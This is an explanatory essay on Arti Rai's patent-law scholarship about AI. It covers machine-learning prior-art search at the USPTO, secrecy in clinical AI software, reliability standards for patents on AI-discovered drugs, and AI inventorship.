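Rai has kept working on the problem, most recently in a 2025 article on patents for the manufacturing platforms that companies use to make many different biologics. In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping a costly clinical trial that it had often required for biosimilars. That would make competition cheaper, but competitors would still have to work out the manufacturing process themselves.

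### Software that searches the prior art

Rai came to AI partly through the USPTO's work. In *When Biopharma Meets Software* (2015), she and Vishnubhakat studied how the agency handled patents in bioinformatics, which uses software to analyse biological data. Drug patents had a fairly good reputation for quality and software patents a poor one, so a field that combined the two was a useful test. In *Machine Learning at the Patent Office* (2019), Rai asked whether patent examiners should use machine learning in their work.

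In a 2015 government survey, 67% of patent examiners said they had less time than they needed to search the prior art. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman had estimated that doubling examiners' hours would cost up to $660 million a year but save more than that by reducing rounds of examination and litigation. Rai reasoned that software would be worth buying if it brought the same savings for less.

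Examiners searched mostly by keyword. An examiner searching for "arthritis" and "enzyme" can miss an article about "joint inflammation" and a "protease", and some applicants choose unusual words on purpose. Machine learning can overcome this problem. One older method, latent semantic analysis, finds which words tend to appear in the same documents. If "gene" and "encode" often occur together, the program links them to one concept. It then positions each document according to its concepts, so documents on the same subject are close together even if they share few words. The USPTO could also train a program on the documents that led examiners to reject earlier applications.

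Those earlier searches were hurried, so a program trained on them would miss some of the same prior art. Rai wanted the training data to include prior art that challengers found later, at the PTAB or in court. She also warned that the data would become outdated as inventors combined fields that used to be separate.

The harder legal question was whether an examiner could rely on a result nobody could explain. Rai thought the answer should depend on the stakes. A federal court had let teachers in Houston challenge a secret algorithm whose scores could get them fired. Less is at stake in a patent application, because the applicant does not yet own a property right. More importantly, the program only finds the document. The examiner then reads it and explains in writing why it makes the invention obvious, and the applicant can answer that explanation without knowing how the search worked.

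Rai made one exception, which concerns obviousness. To show that an invention is obvious, an examiner may use only prior art that comes from the inventor's field or bears on the problem the inventor was trying to solve. If a program finds an article from a distant field and the USPTO relies on the program's own similarity measure to call it relevant, the agency may have to explain that measure. Even then, Rai thought the agency could describe the method without publishing the source code or training data.

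The USPTO was more cautious. Its own scientists built a search tool called Sigma, which let examiners choose how much weight to give the title, claims or other parts of an application. In an experiment on business students, those with a computer science background searched more efficiently with Sigma, but the others did better with an ordinary keyword search. The agency also hired the company AI Patents in 2016 but gave it no follow-up contract. The company said full transparency was a sticking point. In 2018 the USPTO told suppliers that "black box solutions will not be accepted".

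Rai considered this a mistake because suppliers would keep their best software from the agency, and applicants could study a fully public system to find ways around it. She proposed that the USPTO inspect everything itself, let judges see confidential details in private and publish data on how well the software performs. In her 2025 interview with The Regulatory Review, she still held that AI searches need no additional regulatory safeguards, because applicants have no due process right at stake and examiners already have to record their reasons.

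The USPTO's newer tools mostly fit that argument. Since 2022, examiners have had a similarity search that takes an application and returns related patent documents, which they still have to read and apply. In a pilot that began in October 2025, the agency sent applicants a list of up to ten documents before an examiner took up the case. Its software had ranked the documents as relevant. Nobody explained the ranking, but the list was not a rejection, and applicants did not have to respond.

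Rai's argument is weaker when the software misses a relevant article. The examiner may then grant a bad patent, and the written reasons won't reveal the error because they won't discuss that article. The applicant has no reason to complain, while competitors and patients bear the harm. For detecting such errors, the performance data that Rai asked for in 2019 matters more than an explanation of each result. Zheng, in *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?*, estimated from USPTO data that combining machine learning with examiners' judgment could raise citations to patents by up to 26%. That suggests better selection, but citations measure a patent's influence rather than its validity.

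### Secrecy in medical software

Secrecy is riskier when software advises a doctor. Suppose a company trains a program on mammograms that radiologists have labelled as showing cancer or not, then tests it on images set aside from the same collection. Even if the program scores well, it may do worse at a hospital with different patients or scanners. If the company keeps its data secret, the hospital may not be able to judge that risk.

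In *Accountability, Secrecy, and Innovation in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software* (2020), funded by the Greenwall Foundation, Rai, Sharma and Silcox investigated what developers disclosed. They reviewed patent, FDA and liability law and interviewed developers and the institutions that buy the software. They covered only programs that stay fixed after training because, to their knowledge, the FDA had not cleared any that kept learning. A companion report, *Trust, but Verify* (2020), also drew on a private workshop and a public meeting in Washington.

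Developers regarded their training data and the details of the trained model as central to their competitive advantage. Some partly blamed patent law for their secrecy. In 2012 and 2014 the Supreme Court had made it harder to patent diagnostic methods and software, and this kind of program is both. A patent protects an invention even after its owner publishes the details, so a company that is unsure of getting one has more reason to keep those details secret. Rai and colleagues concluded that stronger patent protection might help, especially for small firms, though they wanted to weigh that against the risk of bad patents. The patents themselves revealed little, but a company that had one could publish details elsewhere and still be protected.

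Neither the FDA nor hospitals were asking for the details that developers most wanted to protect. The authors did not find this alarming in itself, because most of the programs so far carried low or moderate risk. They were more concerned about evidence of performance. The FDA did not always seem to demand rigorous tests, and its public documents often contained almost no information about the model or its training data. Some hospitals accepted test results based only on images that the developer had held back from its own collection.

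Their recommendations were meant to preserve the commercial secrets. Developers and the FDA would publish summaries of the training data and process. For riskier software, the FDA and hospitals would ask for tests on completely independent data, and the FDA would have a procedure for inspecting the full model and data in confidence. Rai's clinical trial data committee had made a similar distinction between what a regulator sees and what the public sees.

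A summary can reveal some serious mistakes. In one well-known case, a program meant to predict patients' future health needs instead predicted their future medical spending, so it underestimated the needs of groups that received less care, including Black patients. Anyone who knew what the program predicted could have questioned that choice without seeing its code. Other mistakes are visible only in the data, which is why the confidential inspection matters.

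FDA policy in 2026 has moved towards publishing summaries, mostly through nonbinding guidance. Draft guidance from January 2025 asked developers to describe their data and performance, and suggested a short public "model card" for each product. In January 2026 the agency also relaxed its oversight of some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, as long as the clinician can review the basis for it, so the hospital has to do more of the checking for those products.

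### "Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning"

In *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning* (2021), Price and Rai considered what scientists could learn from opaque software, whereas most writing on such software concerns what its makers owe to the people it affects. Biology is opaque too, and a program that predicts disease well may have picked up a pattern that no researcher has noticed. If experts can examine the program, they can turn that pattern into a hypothesis and test it.

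The mammogram program might give weight to a texture in healthy-looking tissue that radiologists ignore. The texture could be an early sign of cancer, or it could be a mark left by one hospital's scanner, which researchers have found can mislead software for reading chest X-rays. To find out which, outside scientists would need to run the program on new images and compare those images with the training data, and the developer's secrecy prevents both. A complex model is hard to understand even when everything about it is public, but companies choose whether to keep information secret, so the law can change their incentives.

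This calls for much more openness than the study of clinical software did. A published summary and a confidential FDA inspection may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy the program, but a biologist trying to explain its predictions needs the model and the data. Price and Rai had encountered the same problem with antibody B, where the FDA's confidential files could be useful to the agency but not to other scientists.

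## How reliable a drug patent should be when AI finds the molecule

In 2025 Rai turned from what developers disclose about their software to the quality of what the software produces. In *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, she argued that applicants should have to give better evidence that an invention will work before they can patent it. She calls this reliability and avoids the existing legal term, "credibility", because the standard for it is so low. Duke Law School announced the essay as forthcoming in the *UC Davis Law Review* in *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025), but in January 2026 Duke still listed it as in preparation.

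### Untested molecules as patents and as prior art

Rai starts with the utility requirement, under which an applicant must state a use that is credible, specific and substantial. She argues that in practice "credible" rules out little besides perpetual motion machines, while "specific" and "substantial" rule out only throwaway uses, such as using a computer as a doorstop. The examiner has to show that the stated use is not believable, and according to the USPTO's manual, such refusals are rare. Applicants may also describe experiments that nobody has run.

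A separate rule, enablement, does restrain broad claims. Amgen had identified 26 antibodies that could lower cholesterol by blocking a particular protein, but it claimed all antibodies that worked in the same way, possibly millions of them. The Supreme Court held those claims invalid in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Rai approves of the decision, but it does not restrain narrow claims. If chemists can make a molecule and the applicant suggests a use for it, a claim to that one molecule normally meets the rule, even if the molecule has poor prospects as a drug.

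The standard for prior art is even lower. A patent application must at least state a use, but a publication can block someone else's patent without stating one. The law also presumes that a skilled reader could make whatever the publication describes.

Suppose a company has a model generate 50,000 drug-like molecules and posts their structures online with no stated use. One of them is compound C, which nobody makes. Six years later another company, which has never seen the list, makes compound C, finds that it slows kidney disease in mice and applies for a patent. The examiner finds the list and refuses the claim to the molecule because it is not new. The company could reply that a skilled chemist would not have known how to make compound C from the list, but that argument fails if standard methods work. The company may still get a patent on using compound C to treat kidney disease, but this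 is a weaker right because it does not cover the molecule when a rival sells it for another purpose.

An old patent with a broad formula would usually do less damage than a list of molecules. A formula can cover compound C without naming it, so C may still count as new, although it might be obvious. A list identifies every molecule on it, and software can turn a formula into a list with very little effort.

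Drug companies usually decide whether to start clinical trials by looking at the patent on the molecule itself. Rai cites the legal scholar Benjamin Roin, who collected evidence, including interviews, that companies drop promising molecules if they cannot get strong patents on them. The company that tested compound C may therefore not take it into clinical trials, and the company that listed it never meant to develop it.

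Rai's next premise is that AI makes such ideas easy to produce. Industry analysts say that most large drug companies work with about 10 million compounds, while estimates of all possible drug-like molecules range from 10³³ to 10⁶⁰. Rai doubts that a larger number of molecules is useful in itself. But she takes seriously John Villasenor's warning that firms could file thousands of AI-generated applications, or publish ideas in bulk to stop others from patenting them. In 2024 the USPTO asked the public whether an AI-generated disclosure that no human had reviewed should get the usual presumption that it works.

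Careful developers can therefore lose out because a faster company already owns the patent or because an untested idea has made a patent impossible. The risk of being beaten also encourages companies to file before they have tested much. Rai connects this with the failure of about 90% of the compounds that enter clinical trials, which some analysts blame partly on poor early testing. She makes this connection cautiously, since human biology is complicated and the FDA has the main responsibility for testing before trials.

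Her account of the law is solid, but the prediction of a flood is less certain. The essay gives no example of an AI-generated list that stopped a drug.

### What AI-native firms put in their patents

To see how companies report their use of AI, Rai looked for AI-native firms, meaning drug developers that present AI as central to finding drugs. Her team started with 508 companies from an investment database. They kept 28 that had at least three patents and whose marketing suggested they relied on AI alone, then added 12 that an earlier review identified as AI-native firms with drugs in trials. As of December 2023, these 40 firms held 135 patents on the likely products of AI, such as molecules and new ways to use them, and only four of those patents mentioned AI.

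Rai suspects that the firms do not disclose AI use because they are afraid of endangering their patents. But drug patents seldom include much about discovery, whatever the method. The 50 she read, chosen at random from an earlier study, generally just mentioned the older molecules that the chemists had altered. Rai acknowledges that some firms may also exaggerate their use of AI to attract investors, and would then have less to report. The count therefore does not establish why AI-native firms leave AI use out of their patents.

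Rai and Janet Freilich, a patent scholar at Boston University, used a different sample for *What Patents on AI-Derived Drugs Reveal*, published in *Science* in 2025. They searched 116 AI-native firms and examined 77 patents on small-molecule drugs. They matched each with a patent from a company outside the AI group that had used the same law firm, was in the same USPTO size category and had a priority date within two years. Their main interest was in vivo testing, which means testing a compound in living animals. Rose Hughes gave the results in IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?*, a critical response on an intellectual property blog:

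| | AI-native firms | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Patents with any in vivo data | 23% | 47% |
| Average number of compounds tested in vivo per patent | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Share of disclosed compounds tested in vivo | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Patents with tests of toxicity or of how the body absorbs and processes the drug | 12% | 26% |
| Patents that disclose a specific formulation | 1% | 14% |

The 23% and 47% are shares of patents, or about 18 of the 77 compared with 36, although Duke Law School describes them as shares of firms. Judging by the averages, the AI-native firms' patents that included animal data also covered fewer tested compounds, three or four each compared with six or seven for the controls.

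Freilich and Rai worried that these patents would discourage other companies from working on the molecules, and that the patent owners would struggle to find partners because licensees usually want more evidence. They suggested that a company without in vivo data should disclose its computational tests and give other evidence that the compound is viable.

Hughes replied that a patent does not require in vivo data, and that more than half of the control patents had none either. Tests on human cells can be more informative than tests on a mouse that lacks important features of the disease. A potential partner will also examine the company's unpublished data before signing. Leaving out toxicity and formulation data may even be good strategy, because the company can save the data for later patents. Above all, Hughes argued that these firms are in an expensive business and gain nothing from patenting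 molecules that nobody can develop.

The authors had made some of the same concessions. According to Hughes, they accepted that their data show AI-native firms filing with different evidence, but not filing earlier. They could not tell how much the control companies used AI. The patents also predated the spread of AI drafting tools, so the study cannot show how those tools have affected filings.

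Company size may explain part of the difference. Small biotechnology companies tend to file early to attract investors, and the USPTO's small-company category goes up to 500 employees. A ten-person start-up could therefore have been matched with a company that has its own animal laboratory.

Hughes is right that the study measures what companies put in their patents, which may be much less than what they know. Her argument about incentives is less complete, because a company may intend to develop a molecule when it files and then run out of money. Its published application remains prior art, so nobody else can patent the molecule. That can happen with any early filing, which supports Rai's view that a stricter standard should apply to every applicant, not only those who use AI.

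Whether AI finds unusual molecules is a separate question. Drug developers say it does, and that these molecules could lead to treatments that work in new ways. In *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs* (2025), Freilich and Rai extracted molecular structures from patents and compared them. Their preliminary finding was that the average AI-generated drug is no more novel than the controls. "Novel" here means scientifically different from known drugs, which is a stricter standard than the legal test. A few AI-generated molecules could still be very unusual, and those might matter most to patients.

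Freilich and Rai were more favourable to the technology in a later paper, *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs*, published in *Nature Biotechnology* in March 2026. They concluded that the patents show evidence of scientific progress but also reveal new legal challenges.

### Two arguments for early patents

If companies had to test more before filing, some patents would come later. In 1977 the legal scholar Edmund Kitch argued for granting broad patents early, much as a miner stakes a claim before digging. A single owner could then coordinate development, and rivals would not waste money on the same research.

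Rai answers that early patents do not prevent races. The rush to patent genes and internet software in the 1990s was a race for early patents. Another scholar, John Duffy, defended a version of Kitch's theory by arguing that a patent won early also expires early. Rai replies that early expiry can also be a problem if nobody has brought the product to market by then. Kitch's theory also works only if the first company to file is good at developing the invention, or at least willing to license it cheaply. That becomes less likely as AI reduces the skill needed to file first.

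The other argument is about funding for start-ups, and it has better evidence. Joan Farre-Mensa and colleagues found that getting a patent helps a start-up raise venture capital, and that the first patent matters most. A standard that only large companies could afford to meet would therefore do real harm to start-ups.

Rai proposes letting small firms show reliability without animal tests. They could combine cell experiments with an account of how they found and checked the molecule. They could also use public software, such as the SafetAI models the FDA is developing to predict whether a compound will cause cancer, genetic mutations or damage to the liver, kidneys or heart. This is a reasonable answer for a firm that already has some data, but a firm with only a structure and a theory would still have to pay for tests before it had a patent to show investors. Rai accepts that scholars have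 not settled how to balance reliability against delay.

### Stricter standards and a reward for disclosure

Rai's model for reform is the USPTO's response to gene fragments. Many of the DNA sequences in the 1990s rush were only pieces of genes whose function biologists did not yet know. In 1999 the USPTO issued guidance under which examiners would refuse such applications for lack of a specific and substantial use. The Federal Circuit upheld that approach in *In re Fisher* (2005), a case about five fragments of maize DNA whose proposed uses would have suited almost any fragment.

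Rai wants the USPTO to issue similar guidance for all inventions and the Federal Circuit to adopt it. Applicants would have to convince an ordinary scientist in the field that the invention is reliable. They could use analytical reasoning, rigorous tests, a description of a sound discovery method or a combination of these. The FDA would still judge whether a drug is safe and effective in people.

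The precedent fits a bare list of molecules well. It is less useful against a molecule that blocks a disease-related enzyme in a dish, because that use is more specific than any the gene fragments had. The courts would have to go further than they did in *Fisher*, and they no longer defer to the agency on such legal questions. Rai admits that the new test would take examiners more time.

Her main example shows how modest the requirement could be. Insilico Medicine, a company built around AI, used one program to identify a protein called TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and another to design molecules that act on it. Its patent contains cell tests but does not explain the role of AI, and the company apparently did no animal tests before filing. It later published a two-page description of the method in *Nature Biotechnology*, including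 a summary of the training data and of how it had validated the models. Rai thinks that a description like this, together with the cell tests, could satisfy her standard. Steptoe's *An AI Designed Drug Enters Phase III* reports that the drug has since reached the last stage of trials before approval. This is only one case, but it supports Hughes's point that a patent without animal data can cover a serious drug candidate.

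Rai proposes that a disclosure should count as prior art only if it identifies a specific and scientifically plausible use. The list in the earlier example would then no longer block a patent on compound C. But the company that posted the list could have had its software suggest a use for every molecule, so much would depend on how strictly examiners and courts interpreted "plausible".

Rai also wants applicants to report how they used AI. They currently have good reasons not to, because a report might suggest that no human invented the molecule or that the software made it obvious. AI-native firms told the USPTO that, under the Patent Act, how an invention was made cannot count against it. They feared that examiners who knew the method would conclude in hindsight that the molecule had been easy to find. In 2024, two former USPTO directors, Andrei Iancu and Rai's old boss David Kappos, publicly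 argued against the agency's AI guidance. Critics of disclosure complained that researchers refine their prompts many times and should not have to report each step.

Rai answers that a couple of pages would be enough. In return, if the applicant showed enough human involvement, the examiner would say so in the record, and courts could treat that statement as a safe harbour against later challenges to inventorship. Leaving claims about AI out of the patent gives a company limited protection, because an accused infringer can already find those claims in the company's marketing. The proposal's weakness is that a hurried examiner would have to judge a company's account of its own research.

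Rai points out that an applicant's private training data and know-how are not prior art, so an examiner cannot use them to argue that the invention was obvious. A clear account of the method might even help the applicant. IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025) suggests that AI use could be evidence against obviousness if the system finds unexpected benefits or new applications.

AI can also improve the testing itself. Scientists at the drug company AbbVie trained a model on safety data for more than a million compounds, then tried it on 857 molecules that had failed in trials or won approval. It correctly predicted more than 70% of the known unintended effects. More than half of its predictions for the failed drugs were new, and these may be discoveries or mistakes. Most companies cannot build such a model, because the best clinical data belong to a few large firms that keep them secret.

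### Who counts as the inventor

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human can be an inventor under the Patent Act. Rai agrees, and doubts that the Constitution would let Congress change the rule. She would give credit to people who build and test an AI system for a particular problem, and to those who check and refine its results. Someone who types a generic question would not qualify, nor would the makers of a general-purpose model.

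This would change the law. Courts usually look for conception, the moment when a person forms the complete idea of the invention, and confirming that someone else's idea works is not enough. Rai acknowledged that the change would have to come from Congress or the courts, but she thought the USPTO had made a good start. The test in its February 2024 guidance was whether a person had made a "significant" contribution. In one of the guidance's examples, two scientists who improved an AI-generated cancer compound in the laboratory counted as inventors. Rai's main criticism was that the guidance gave applicants almost no reason to disclose AI use.

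In November 2025 the USPTO entirely withdrew its 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions. Its replacement, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), applies the same legal standard to every invention, with or without AI. The 2024 guidance had borrowed a test for deciding which members of a human team are joint inventors. The agency now considers that a mistake because an AI system cannot be an inventor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Scraps Biden-Era AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance* (2025). A person must have formed a "definite and complete idea" of the claimed invention, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*.

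The new guidance is less helpful to Rai's proposal. A chemist who changes the structure an AI suggested can still say that the final molecule was their own idea. That is harder to say for a chemist who only tested the suggestion and found that it worked, even though Rai wants to reward that kind of checking.

*AI Is Inventing Molecules*, a 2026 law review article, criticises the agency for treating AI as a mere laboratory tool. It argues that the resulting patents could name the wrong inventors and be impossible to correct. It proposes that Congress let the owners of an invention apply for a patent without naming any inventor. That would solve the legal problem but remove one of Rai's ways of encouraging people to check what the AI produces.

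Insilico shows the risk under the present rules. Its patents name only people as inventors, but Steptoe notes that the company's own published research points to a substantial role for AI. A competitor could use that research to attack the patents in court. Rai's safe harbour would help a company in this position, but the current guidance provides no legal basis for it.

### If human input becomes unnecessary

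Rai expects a larger change if general-purpose AI can reliably answer a simple request for a new drug. The molecule might then be obvious and have no human inventor, in which case nobody could patent it, but someone would still have to pay for the trials. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that once AI can find promising molecules quickly, testing and approval will determine how fast treatments reach patients.

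For that situation, Rai prefers exclusivity tied to safety testing. The FDA already grants this on a limited scale. When a company wins approval for a new small-molecule drug, competitors generally cannot rely on its trial data for five years. This protection does not depend on who first published the structure, so it would be available for compound C despite the list. It also starts at approval, whereas a patent loses years of its term during trials. Eric Budish, Roin and Heidi Williams found that cancer drug companies favour treatments for late-stage disease, where trials are shorter, over prevention and early treatment. Exclusivity that starts at approval would reduce that bias.

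Five years may be too short to recoup the cost of a long series of trials, and Roin has proposed a much longer period. Even then, a company that had spent years testing compound C would be protected from generic copies for a time, but not from a rival that ran its own trials on a similar molecule designed by AI. *AI and Drug Patents* (Quinn, 2026) discusses whether such "super-fast followers", which can quickly analyse a published invention and pursue related candidates, threaten drug innovation.
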